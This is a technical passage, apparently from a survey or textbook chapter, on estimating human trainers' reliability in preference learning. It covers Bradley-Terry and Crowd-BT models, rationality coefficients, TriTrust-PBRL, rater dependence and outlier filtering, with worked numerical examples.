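Most of these methods build on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let R(A) be the total reward of behaviour A, and let Δ = R(A) − R(B) be the reward gap between A and B. The probability that a trainer prefers A is

$$\sigma(\Delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

If the behaviours are equally good, the probability of preferring A is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 at a gap of 1 and to 0.95 at a gap of 3. The gap is the log-odds of preferring A, so if people choose A three times out of four, the gap is log 3, or about 1.1. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the gaps unchanged, so comparisons can't determine that constant.

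People may not choose this way. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that it is unclear what the fitted rewards mean when the data violate the model. For example, if most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce all three preferences.

In this model, a trainer no longer has a single reliability C. Even someone who follows the reward faithfully picks the better behaviour only 73 per cent of the time when the gap is 1. A model of several trainers therefore has to distinguish errors caused by poor trainers from errors caused by hard comparisons, and there are two common ways to do it.

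### Reversed answers and weak preferences

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed a model called Crowd-BT. The trainer forms a Bradley-Terry preference, then reports it correctly with probability q and reverses it otherwise:

$$P(\text{trainer picks A})=q\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-q)\,\sigma(-\Delta).$$

A trainer with q = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, one with q = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with q = 0 always reports the opposite preference.

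The alternative is to multiply the reward gap by a *rationality coefficient* α:

$$P(\text{trainer picks A})=\sigma(\alpha\Delta).$$

A trainer with a coefficient of 0 guesses, and one with a negative coefficient tends to prefer the worse behaviour. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used such coefficients to rank a fixed list of items.

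The two models make identical predictions for a faithful trainer, a guesser and a trainer who reverses everything, but their predictions differ for trainers in between. The table shows the percentage of the time a trainer with q = 0.8 and one with α = 0.6 would each pick the better behaviour.

| Reward gap | Faithful trainer | Crowd-BT, q = 0.8 | Coefficient, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55 | 53 | 53 |
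| 1 | 73 | 64 | 65 |
| 2 | 88 | 73 | 77 |
| 5 | 99 | 80 | 95 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 | 99.8 |

The trainer modelled by Crowd-BT and the one modelled by the rationality coefficient are almost indistinguishable on close comparisons. On easy comparisons, the Crowd-BT trainer still gives the wrong answer one time in five, while the other almost never does. Crowd-BT therefore suits someone who sometimes presses the wrong button, and the rationality coefficient suits someone who has trouble seeing small differences in quality.

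The choice of model also affects how much harm a careless mistake can do. Suppose the trainer picks the worse behaviour when the reward gap is 10. Under Crowd-BT, the probability of this is 1 in 5, but with α = 0.6 it is 1 in 400. The fit will then lower the trainer's coefficient or shrink the reward gap to make that one mistake less improbable.

A third model, from *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025), assumes that a trainer either follows the Bradley-Terry model or tosses a coin. Someone who tosses a coin 40 per cent of the time answers in the same pattern as a Crowd-BT trainer who reverses 20 per cent of their answers, so this model is Crowd-BT with q restricted to 0.5 and above. The restriction prevents the model from using the answers of a trainer who is usually wrong, but it also rules out a solution in which all the rewards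 are reversed. In a set of image comparisons from unscreened people, the new method correctly ranked the reference image first and Crowd-BT did not. Aczel et al. fitted the two models in different ways, though, so the restriction may not be the reason.

### The free scale and the free sign

With rationality coefficients, the probability of an answer depends only on the product αΔ. A trainer will choose A 73 per cent of the time if α = 1 and the gap is 1, if α = 0.5 and the gap is 2, or if α = −1 and the gap is −1. If we double every reward and halve every coefficient, or reverse the sign of both, the predicted answers stay the same.

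The free scale is harmless to the agent, because doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. However, it limits what an operator can learn about the trainers from the coefficients. If the answers are close to random, the trainers may be poor or the behaviours may be nearly equal in quality. An operator who sets the largest coefficient to 1 can identify the most reliable trainer in the group, but can't tell how reliable that trainer is.

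Crowd-BT avoids this problem only when some comparisons are easy. On those, the rate at which a trainer picks the better behaviour levels off at q, so q can be estimated. If all the comparisons are close, the data determine only the product (2q − 1)Δ, and the scale is again undetermined.

Ratios between trainers' coefficients are easier to recover. Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same pair many times, and Ana picks A 88 per cent of the time and Ben 73 per cent. Their log-odds are 2 and 1, so Ana's coefficient is twice Ben's, whatever the gap between A and B. If Cleo picks A 27 per cent of the time, her log-odds are −1, so her coefficient is the negative of Ben's. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) shows that these ratios can be estimated from the trainers' choices without extra calibration data, provided all the trainers have the same underlying rewards.

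The ratios also matter for the reward. If Ana and Ben judged two different pairs with equal gaps, assuming they were equally rational would make the estimated gap twice as large for Ana's pair as for Ben's. The fitted reward would then exaggerate the differences that the more rational trainers judged. *Relatively Rational* reports that estimating the coefficients worked better than assuming they were equal in a test where agents built their policies from the fitted rewards.

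The free sign is more dangerous because Crowd-BT can easily learn a reversed reward, as Chen and colleagues showed in simulation. In their simulation, 100 annotators compared 400 pairs drawn from 100 items, with ten answers per pair. They initialised Crowd-BT with every annotator treated as perfect, then measured how often the fitted scores put two items in the right order. When the annotators' average q was 0.67, Crowd-BT ordered 87 per cent of pairs correctly, against 80 per cent for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When the average q was 0.33, it ordered only 11 per cent correctly, so its ranking was largely reversed.

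Chen and colleagues corrected this by using each annotator's score on just five comparisons with known answers as the starting value of q, which raised accuracy from 11 to 90 per cent. Five answers give only a rough idea of one person's reliability, but the scores of 100 people together leave little doubt about the direction.

### Ranking a fixed list of items

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit rationality coefficients with a version of EM. Their method gives each item its own reward and alternates between updating the rewards and the coefficients. For trainer k, let $d_i$ be the reward of the item the trainer chose in comparison i minus the reward of the item the trainer rejected. The update is

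$$\alpha_k=\frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}.$$

The weight $\kappa_i$ is 0.25 if the current estimates make both items equally likely to be chosen, and smaller if they make the outcome more predictable. The coefficient is positive if the chosen items have higher rewards on balance. Suppose a trainer judges ten pairs that all have a gap of 2 and picks the better item in eight. Starting from 0.5, the coefficient moves to 0.65, then 0.68, and settles at 0.69. The final coefficient times the gap is 1.39, the log-odds of eight right answers to two wrong ones.

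To fix the scale, Shejole and colleagues shift the rewards so that their average is zero and rescale them to a standard size. The starting values or a prior that favours positive coefficients must fix the sign, because flipping the sign of every reward leaves the average and size unchanged.

They also prove that each round of the algorithm comes close to the best solution available in that round, although the algorithm, like other forms of EM, can stop at a local optimum. The proof applies under narrower conditions than those in which the method is used. It assumes that all rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1, where even a faithful trainer would pick the better item at most 55 per cent of the time. It also requires a number of comparisons that grows with the number of trainers times the number of items. In their larger data set, in which people judged which of two faces was older, there are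 4,091 workers and 9,150 photographs, which gives a product of 37 million, but only about 250,000 comparisons.

On those photographs, their method ordered 79.2 per cent of pairs correctly and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model 79.0 per cent. The data's collectors had already removed workers who failed test questions with large age differences, so there were probably few bad workers left to find. On a smaller set of comparisons of passages by reading difficulty, the figures were 69.6 and 68.0 per cent, and Crowd-BT did best with 70.0. Neither way of modelling reliability was clearly better on real answers, but the new method was much faster, taking 7 seconds on the photographs compared with 138 for Crowd-BT.

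Estimating reliability helped more when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the photograph data, up to 44 per cent of all workers. The methods that ignore reliability deteriorated sharply. The methods with rationality coefficients held up best, followed by Crowd-BT.

### Learning the reward and the trust together

A reinforcement learner needs rewards for behaviours that nobody has judged, and its behaviour keeps changing as it learns. TriTrust-PBRL, the method of Hosseini and colleagues, therefore replaces the list of item rewards with a neural network. It adds one coefficient per trainer to an existing algorithm called PEBBLE, which repeatedly collects comparisons, fits the reward network and trains the agent on the result. The network and the coefficients minimise a joint loss,

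$$\mathcal L=-\sum_k\sum_{(w,l)\in D_k}\log\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,[R(w)-R(l)]\big),$$

where $D_k$ contains trainer k's comparisons, w is the behaviour the trainer chose and l is the one the trainer rejected. With every coefficient equal to 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

The derivative of the loss shows how each coefficient changes during training. For two behaviours with a reward gap ΔR, let y be 1 if the trainer picks the first and 0 otherwise. Then

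$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\alpha_k}=\sum\big[\sigma(\alpha_k\Delta R)-y\big]\,\Delta R,$$

and training moves the coefficient in the opposite direction. Suppose a trainer's coefficient is 0.5 and the gap is 2, so the predicted chance of picking the first behaviour is 0.73. If the trainer picks it, the derivative is −0.54 and the coefficient rises. If not, the derivative is 1.46 and the coefficient falls by almost three times as much. The two effects balance if the trainer picks the first behaviour 73 per cent of the time. For a trainer who guesses, the average derivative is 0.46, so the coefficient drifts down towards zero. A trainer who usually picks the behaviour with the lower reward ends up with a negative coefficient, which reverses their answers.

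These estimates depend on the reward network's current ranking. If the network has the ranking backwards, good trainers get negative coefficients and hostile ones get positive ones. The same problem arises when an agent grades trainers against its own policy, except that here the trainers' answers are the only source of the reward.

Hosseini and colleagues made three changes to keep training stable. First, they squash each coefficient into the range from −1 to 1 and divide it by the largest in the group:

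$$\bar\alpha_k=\frac{\tanh\alpha_k}{\max_j|\tanh\alpha_j|}.$$

This fixes the scale. It also means that all trainers start with equal influence, even though the raw coefficients start at just 0.01.

Second, they give less weight to trainers with small coefficients when updating the reward. A trainer whose coefficient is half the largest already has half as much influence on the reward. The weighting reduces this to a quarter, so guessers do less damage before the method has identified them.

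Third, at every training step they update the reward while holding the coefficients fixed, and the coefficients while holding the reward fixed. Without this separation, the extra weights would give the method a second, unintended way to lower the loss by changing the coefficients.

### When the comparisons determine the reward

Hosseini and colleagues prove an identifiability theorem with two conditions, both of which ignore trainers who guess. The first is that the comparisons link all the behaviours, directly or through a chain. The second is that shared comparisons link all the trainers. Two trainers are linked if they have judged the same pair and its two behaviours have different rewards. If both conditions hold, any two solutions that predict the same answers must satisfy

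$$R'=aR+b,\qquad \alpha_k'=\frac{\alpha_k}{a}$$

for some constants a and b, where a is not zero. Dividing by the largest coefficient leaves only a = 1 and a = −1, which are the correct solution and its reversal.

The proof relies on the fact that a trainer's answers determine only the product of that trainer's coefficient and each gap they judged. A second solution can therefore multiply all of that trainer's gaps by some factor if it divides the coefficient by the same factor. If two trainers have judged the same pair, their factors must be equal, because a solution gives each pair only one gap. If chains of shared pairs connect all the trainers, they must all have the same factor.

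If the trainers have no pairs in common, each might have a separate factor, which could be negative. Suppose Ana compares only A with B and Ben compares only B with C. Reversing the signs of both Ben's coefficient and the gap between B and C would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the operator could not tell from the data whether Ben was helpful or hostile. There would be one unknown sign per trainer instead of one for the whole group.

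The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. For example, if Ana compares A with B and B with C, and Ben compares A with C, they share no pair. But the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so we can calculate the ratio of their coefficients unless that sum is zero.

In all of Hosseini and colleagues' policy tests, the trainers judged separate sets of pairs, so the theorem does not cover them. The reward network still connected the trainers, because fitting it to one trainer's answers also changes its predictions for behaviours that other trainers judged. Hosseini and colleagues say this helps the optimisation but is not a proof of identifiability. It probably works better when the trainers judge similar behaviours. If all the trainers judge similar clips, a network that learns from Ana will make useful predictions about Ben's clips. If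 Ben alone judged one part of the task, a flexible network could fit his reversed answers by learning a reversed reward for that part.

### Starting from zero reward

Even when the conditions hold, the method must still choose between the correct reward and its reversal. Hosseini and colleagues let the first steps of training settle this. Their reward network starts by assigning zero to every behaviour, so no trainer's answers agree or disagree with it yet. Every comparison therefore has equal influence on the first update, which moves the reward in the direction the answers favour on balance. Trainers who agree with that direction then gain trust, and those who disagree lose it or acquire a negative coefficient.

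To test this, they simulated four trainers who each judged 256 pairs, with no pairs in common and no agent to train. They compared starting from zero with starting from large random rewards. The table shows how often the fitted reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true reward, over 200 random seeds.

| Trainers | Large random start | Zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 18% | 100% |
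| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 62.5% | 0% |

With three reliable trainers and one adversary, the zero start gave the reliable trainers an average coefficient of 0.84 and the adversary −0.84. With three adversaries, it produced the reversed reward every time. The zero start therefore follows the majority of trainers and fails whenever most of them are wrong.

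Hosseini and colleagues attribute the poor results of the random start to initial rewards that point in an arbitrary direction, which training then reinforces. But an arbitrary direction should be right about half the time, and the method found the correct sign only 18 per cent of the time with three reliable trainers and a guesser. With even larger random rewards, the rate fell to zero, so a large start seems to work against the majority for a reason this explanation doesn't cover. Small random rewards are safe in practice. With a reliable majority, the method still found the correct sign at least 92 per cent of the time when the typical starting gap was 0.5, about what a standard network would produce.

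They then tried all 66 ways of dividing ten trainers into reliable, guessing and adversarial. With the zero start, the method found the correct sign about 99 per cent of the time on average when reliable trainers outnumbered adversaries. It did no better than chance when the two groups were the same size, and it learned the reversed reward when there were more adversaries. Guessers made little difference, except that a large number of them made the results less clear-cut when the other two groups were close in size. The reliable trainers therefore don't need to be a majority of the whole group.

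In these tests, every trainer answered the same number of questions, and the reliable trainers were as consistent as the adversaries. Since the first update sums over answers rather than trainers, a single adversary who answered more questions than everyone else combined could probably determine the sign.

The method also worked with milder adversaries. When one of four trainers followed the reversed reward only weakly, the method found the correct sign in every run and gave that trainer a smaller negative coefficient. It also succeeded when the fourth trainer instead reversed answers at random half the time, giving that trainer a coefficient near zero.

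### Tests on simulated robots

Hosseini and colleagues next trained agents on simulated robot tasks, using four simulated trainers, three of them reliable. They compared TriTrust-PBRL with ordinary PEBBLE, which gives every trainer equal weight, and with RIME and MCP, two methods designed to limit the harm from wrong labels without using information about who gave them. Each result is an average over ten runs.

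The differences were largest when the fourth trainer was an adversary. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85 per cent of the time. RIME reached roughly half that rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL reached a return of about 800, and the best of the other three reached 570. TriTrust-PBRL also kept a high success rate at opening a door, while PEBBLE did much worse. When the fourth trainer guessed instead, all the methods learned the sweeping task and the gaps were smaller.

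Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP were not designed for trainers who systematically reverse their answers. The comparison shows that knowing who gave each answer is valuable when one trainer in four is consistently wrong, a situation that may be rare among real trainers. All the trainers were simulated using the same model of how people choose that the method assumes.

A consistent adversary can even be more useful than a guesser. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, agents with two reliable trainers and three guessers earned an average return of 263. Replacing one guesser with an adversary raised it to 533. This replacement helped in three of the four cases Hosseini and colleagues could compare, and the average gain across all four was 98 points. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

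TriTrust-PBRL was also compared with a Dawid-Skene variant, which kept the reward network but gave each trainer a probability of reversing the answer, as in Crowd-BT. The test used the walking task with two reliable trainers, two guessers and one adversary. After 200,000 steps, the variant earned about 400 and TriTrust-PBRL more than 800. The variant later levelled off around 850 and dropped to about 700 near the end, while TriTrust-PBRL held steady at about 950.

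Both models can represent these five trainers exactly, because they make identical predictions for faithful trainers, guessers and complete adversaries. This result therefore doesn't show that rationality coefficients describe trainers better, and the difference must come from how the models behave during training. The extra weighting of trusted trainers mattered more than the choice of model. Without it, TriTrust-PBRL levelled off at about 550, well below the Dawid-Skene variant.

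### Reliability that varies from one comparison to the next

A single coefficient per trainer, like a single C, is too simple if people know some parts of a task better than others. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) argue in *The Expertise Problem* that the reliability of an answer depends both on who gave it and on whether that person knows the relevant part of the task.

*Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (Czempin, Freedman and colleagues, 2025) allows the coefficient to depend on the situation. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the method learns a neural reward and each trainer's expertise together from a fixed set of comparisons. It assumes that no trainer is adversarial, so the coefficients can't be negative, which rules out a fit that reverses the signs of the reward and all the coefficients. It uses a trusted subset of the data to decide which version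 of the fitted model to keep, and this check doesn't depend on the trainers being assessed.

*Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* (Zhang and Kashima, 2021) presents Deep Crowd-BT, which estimates a separate reliability for every answer. A small network calculates it from who gave the answer, what other people said about the same pair, and which behaviour scores higher under the current reward. An answer can therefore count for less than usual if trusted people disagree with it. The agent learns entirely from recorded behaviour, so its policy doesn't affect which clips people see.

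Zhang and Kashima tested the method on four Atari games with 2,500 simulated annotators, who were right 70 per cent of the time on average. Each annotator judged at most 20 pairs, and each pair had at most ten answers. In Seaquest and Enduro, the resulting agents scored higher than those trained on majority votes or on unweighted answers. In the other two games, at least one of the simpler methods reached a similar score but learned more slowly.

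The evidence that the additional inputs help is weaker. In Breakout, a version that considered only who gave the answer, which is Crowd-BT with a reward network, did slightly better than the full method. In Seaquest, ignoring the other answers had little effect, but ignoring both the other answers and the current reward lowered the score considerably. These results come from three runs per game. The simulated annotators were equally accurate on easy and hard comparisons, so the tests could not show whether the method copes with people who make more mistakes on hard ones.

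Similar methods now exist for language models, whose developers often have answers from many people but only one or two per question. Hosseini and colleagues describe *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which, much like EM, alternates between estimating how reliable each person is and estimating how likely each answer is to be correct. It then gives doubtful answers less influence in training.

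## Trainers who share mistakes or pursue different goals

Most of the methods described so far treat agreement between trainers as a sign that they are right. That inference assumes that the trainers' errors are conditionally independent, which is false when trainers copy one another, learned the task from the same source or find the same states confusing. The inference also fails when several trainers want the agent to do something other than what the operator intended.

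### When two trainers make the same mistakes

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo still have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, but Cleo now looks at Ben's answer, repeats it three times out of four and gives the opposite answer otherwise. Cleo is still right 60 per cent of the time. Ana still agrees with Ben on 66 per cent of pairs and with Cleo on 58 per cent. But Ben and Cleo now agree on 75 per cent of pairs instead of 54 per cent, and they are both wrong on 22.5 per cent instead of 12 per cent.

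With $q_{23}$ at 0.50 instead of 0.08, the three-trainer formula gives Ana a squared margin of 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.50 = 0.10, which means a reliability of 0.66. Ben gets 1.0 and Cleo 0.75, so Ana, the best trainer, comes last. Each reliability equals how often the trainer agrees with Ben, because the formula finds a hidden answer that would explain all the agreement, and Ben's answers fit perfectly.

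EM has the same best solution. An agent that used these estimates would always follow Ben and be right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a majority vote and 90 per cent for Ana alone. More verdicts would only make the wrong estimates more precise. Even slight copying can change the estimated ranking. Ana loses first place once Ben and Cleo agree on more than 58 per cent of pairs, and drops to last above 66 per cent.

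*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree* (Berti-Equille, 2026) reports a similar reversal among 13 AI systems answering multiple-choice exam questions. Six of them were variants of one small language model, and each answered 43 to 49 per cent of the questions correctly. The Dawid-Skene model ranked these six as the most reliable, and its answers matched the six variants' most common answer 98.8 per cent of the time. The Dawid-Skene answers were correct on 50 per cent of the questions, compared with 62 per cent for a majority vote.

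### States that are hard for everyone

Trainers who have never met can still make errors on the same states, because some states are harder to judge than others. Suppose three equally good trainers are right 95 per cent of the time on easy states and 55 per cent on hard ones, and half the states are hard. Their average reliability is 0.75, so if their errors were independent, any two would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Instead, they agree on 90.5 per cent of easy states and 50.5 per cent of hard ones, an average of 70.5 per cent. From that average, the agreement identity gives an estimated reliability of 0.82, which is higher than the true 0.75.

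This kind of dependence harms the ranking less than copying does. If difficulty shrinks every trainer's margin in the same proportion, all the estimated margins are too large by the same factor, so the order stays correct. The larger problem is overconfidence. If three trainers with a reliability of 0.82 made independent mistakes, their unanimous verdict would be right 99 per cent of the time. When they share difficulty, it is right 92 per cent of the time, and only 65 per cent on hard states.

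In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues proposed a model called GLAD in *Whose Vote Should Count More*. It gives each trainer n an ability $\alpha_n$ and each item i an easiness $\beta_i$, which is always positive:

$$P(\text{trainer } n \text{ is correct on item } i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_n\beta_i}}.$$

This is the same curve as for comparisons with a rationality coefficient, except that easiness replaces the size of the reward gap. As an item gets harder, everyone's accuracy approaches 50 per cent. EM fits the model, and priors on ability and easiness set the scale, which would otherwise be undetermined.

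Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 1,000 simulated images, half of them easy, with 50 simulated labellers. Every labeller was right on the easy images. Good labellers were right on 95 per cent of the hard ones, and poor labellers on 54 per cent. GLAD mislabelled 4.5 per cent of the images, the Dawid-Skene model 8.4 per cent and majority voting 11.2 per cent. The paper gives the ratio of good to poor labellers as 25 to 1, but the published error rates fit the opposite ratio, because a majority vote would almost never be wrong if most labellers were good.

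The Dawid-Skene model did worse because it averages each labeller's accuracy over easy and hard images. Overall, good labellers were right 97.5 per cent of the time and poor ones 77 per cent, which gives a good labeller about three times the weight of a poor one. On the hard images, where the votes were split, a good labeller should have had about 18 times the weight. In GLAD, by contrast, an easy image that everyone gets right has little effect on the estimated abilities.

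In another experiment, 20 online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. GLAD matched the experts' labels on 78 per cent of the photographs and majority voting on 72 per cent. Without a comparison to the Dawid-Skene model, it is unclear how much of that gain came from modelling how difficult each photograph was to judge.

GLAD solves the problem if difficulty is the only shared cause of the trainers' errors. It cannot represent a state that misleads most people, because difficulty never lowers a competent trainer's accuracy below 50 per cent. If a move looks safe to nearly everyone but leads into the ghost, GLAD will treat it as an easy item that nearly everyone judged correctly.

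It also needs several verdicts on each item. The verdicts of the three equal trainers fit a constant reliability of 0.82 exactly as well as they fit a mixture of easy and hard states. With ten such trainers the difference would be obvious, because they would split five to five on 12 per cent of states under the mixture but on only 2 per cent under constant reliability. A reinforcement learner would usually have to pool similar states to get that many verdicts.

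### A consistency check with four trainers

Three trainers' agreement rates can't reveal that two of them are copying, but four trainers provide a check. If their errors are independent, each $q$ is the product of two margins, so

$$q_{12}\,q_{34}=q_{13}\,q_{24}=q_{14}\,q_{23}.$$

All three products equal $m_1m_2m_3m_4$, and statisticians call these equalities tetrad constraints. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) describes their use in testing whether one hidden factor, such as general intelligence, explains the correlations among several measurements. It warns that the classical test relies on a linear model. This isn't a problem for right-or-wrong verdicts, where the products follow directly from independence (with covariances in place of $q$ if trainers are lenient or strict). With more than two possible truths, the equalities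 can fail to hold even when the errors are independent.

Suppose Dan, who has a reliability of 0.8 and judges independently, joins Ana, Ben and Cleo. His values of $q$ with them are 0.48, 0.24 and 0.12. The three products are then

$$q_{12}\,q_{34}=0.038,\qquad q_{13}\,q_{24}=0.038,\qquad q_{14}\,q_{23}=0.24.$$

The first two match even though Cleo is copying Ben, so an operator has to compare all three. The third product shows that something is wrong with either Ben and Cleo's agreement or Ana and Dan's, but it doesn't show which. These two sets of reliabilities predict exactly the same frequency for every combination of verdicts:

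| Trainers who share mistakes | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Cleo | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Ana and Dan | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

In the second row, Ben is always right, and Ana and Dan tend to be wrong together. A fifth independent trainer would make this explanation less plausible, because three people would then have to share their mistakes, but would not rule it out. The agent could take the place of this extra trainer only if its errors were independent of the trainers' errors, which is doubtful once it has learned from them.

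Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without knowing who is ill. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which gave correlated results in patients with the disease. They fitted a model that assumed independence, then looked for pairs of tests whose correlation it failed to reproduce. Across 504 combinations of settings, this common check flagged the correct pair 12.1 per cent of the time and the two independent tests 64.9 per cent of the time. A likely reason is that the model overestimates the accuracy of both dependent tests to account for their strong agreement, so the misfit appears in other pairs.

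Passing the four-trainer test is weak evidence of independence. According to *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), all three equalities hold whenever a single hidden cause drives all four measurements, whatever that cause is. They also hold if three measurements share one cause and the fourth has another. Suppose four trainers learned Pac-Man from an instructor who is right 70 per cent of the time, and each gives the instructor's answer 90 per cent of the time. Their true reliability is 0.66, but they pass the test perfectly and their agreement implies a reliability of 0.9. Trainers who find the same questions difficult also pass if the difficulty shrinks all their margins in proportion.

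Small samples make the problem harder to detect. If Ben and Cleo agreed on 58 per cent of 100 pairs, enough to bring Ben level with Ana, the mismatch between the products would be smaller than its standard error.

### Models for dependent trainers

*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) replaces the independence assumption with a weaker one. It adds a layer of hidden *sources* between the truth and the raters. Each rater follows exactly one source, with some errors. The sources' errors are independent given the truth, and raters who follow the same source are independent given that source's answer. Cleo and Ben would both follow the same source, Ben's own judgement.

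To find the groups, the method adds up how badly the four-rater equalities involving each pair of raters fail. Pairs with high totals probably share a source, so a clustering algorithm uses the totals to group the raters. The method then applies the Spectral Meta-Learner within each group to estimate the source's answers, and again across the groups to estimate the truth.

Jaffe and colleagues tested this on three data sets from a competition to detect cancer mutations, each with predictions from about a hundred programs on over 100,000 cases. The average of their method's error rates on true and false mutations was 1.6, 2.3 and 1.8 per cent on the three sets, compared with 1.7, 2.8 and 2.3 per cent for EM under the independence assumption. Giving the independence-based rule every program's exact accuracy did not improve on EM's figures. The rule's weakness was therefore that it counted near-copies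 as separate evidence when combining the answers.

A team of human trainers would supply far less data than the simulation, which had 20 raters and 10,000 items. Even there, the method stayed close to the best possible accuracy only while the one dependent group had six members or fewer. Jaffe and colleagues also acknowledge that the model is not identifiable in general. For example, if all the raters follow one source, no one can tell from their verdicts whether that source is the truth.

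Another approach adds a direct link between each pair of raters, which makes them more or less likely to give the same answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that if these links are the same whatever the truth, the best rule is still a weighted vote, though with different weights. If the links depend on the truth, agreement is evidence about the truth. In one example, every rater says yes half the time regardless of the truth, but the raters tend to agree only when the truth is yes. A method that assumes independence gets no information from these votes, however many raters there are, but a rule that checks how lopsided the vote is becomes almost perfectly accurate as raters are added.

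Adding links quickly creates more unknowns than the data can determine. Four trainers' right-or-wrong verdicts provide 15 independent frequencies, and the ordinary model with full confusion matrices already has nine unknowns. A separate link for each of the six pairs under each possible truth would add 12 more, for a total of 21. The data then contain too little information for a unique estimate, as Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) point out in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which links to include, using facts such as who trained together or who can see whose answers.

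If the operator knows the groups, a simpler option is to have the members of each group share a single vote. Berti-Equille did this for AI systems built on the same language model, which raised accuracy on the exam questions from 62 to 72 per cent. The gain depended on the largest group being less accurate than the others. In random subsets of the systems where this was true, sharing votes beat a majority vote 98 per cent of the time. Where the largest group was the most accurate, it did worse than a majority vote 84 per cent of the time. Berti-Equille tried two statistics based only on the answers, and neither could reliably distinguish these cases.

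Ignoring dependence between trainers may still be better than the alternatives when little is known about them. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the accuracy estimates but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

### Mistakes and different goals

A trainer may also disagree with the others because they want something else. Suppose an operator wants Pac-Man to score as many points as possible, but two of the trainers want it to stay well away from the ghost. The right verdict differs between the two goals on 20 per cent of moves, and every trainer gives the right verdict for their own goal 95 per cent of the time. The two cautious trainers are then right about the operator's goal on 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77 per cent of moves. A trainer who shares the operator's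 goal but is careless could also be right 77 per cent of the time.

A single C cannot distinguish the careless trainer from the cautious ones, but the pattern of their answers can. The careless trainer's errors can occur on any move, while 83 per cent of the cautious trainers' apparent errors occur on moves where the goals conflict. Two careless trainers at 0.77 would agree 65 per cent of the time, whereas the two cautious ones agree 90.5 per cent of the time. These patterns appear only if the agent's behaviour forces a choice between the goals, which is why the minority in the Crowd-PrefRL experiment could no longer be detected later in training.

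Even a clear pattern doesn't prove that the trainers have a different goal. Two people who wrongly believe that the ghost moves two squares at a time would also reject moves near it and agree with each other. The operator can ask them why they rejected a move, or show them how the ghost moves and see whether their answers change. The correction should remove a false belief but not a preference for caution.

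### Filters that remove people who disagree

Operators often remove trainers with unusual answers before learning from the rest. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) describe one such method in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*. Each side of a disputed item splits one penalty point equally among its members, so a lone dissenter gets a full point and nine people on the other side get a ninth each. The method flags the workers with the highest average penalties as suspected adversaries. Removing up to ten workers with their methods improved the accuracy of several aggregation algorithms by 9.8 per cent on average. The approach assumes an honest majority, and they prove that sophisticated adversaries can make themselves indistinguishable from an equal number of honest workers.

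Outlier filters can also remove honest people with minority views. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two data sets whose collectors had already identified spammers from evidence such as failed attention checks. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their experiences of such work.

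Two of the filters score people mainly by how often they agree with others. The third, MACE, resembles the Dawid-Skene model but assumes that each person either gives the true answer or follows a personal spamming habit. Fleisig and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring people and checked how many were spammers. On the harmful-language data, the filters worked best when they removed only 2 to 4 per cent of people. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone did. As the filters removed more people, the average answers eventually diverged from those of the genuine participants, and the range of opinions usually narrowed.

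The filters failed partly because they were designed on the assumption that spammers are erratic. Most real spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with other people fairly often, so a filter based on agreement may keep that person and remove a thoughtful dissenter. In simulations, all three filters detected random clickers well. The two agreement filters missed people who always gave the most common answer, while MACE detected them in one data set but not in the other.

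These results come from only two data sets, and some people whom the collectors called spammers may have been genuine. Still, the results are a good reason for an operator to remove very few trainers based on their answers alone. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also using unambiguous test questions and the time people spend on each item.

### When to assume a single truth

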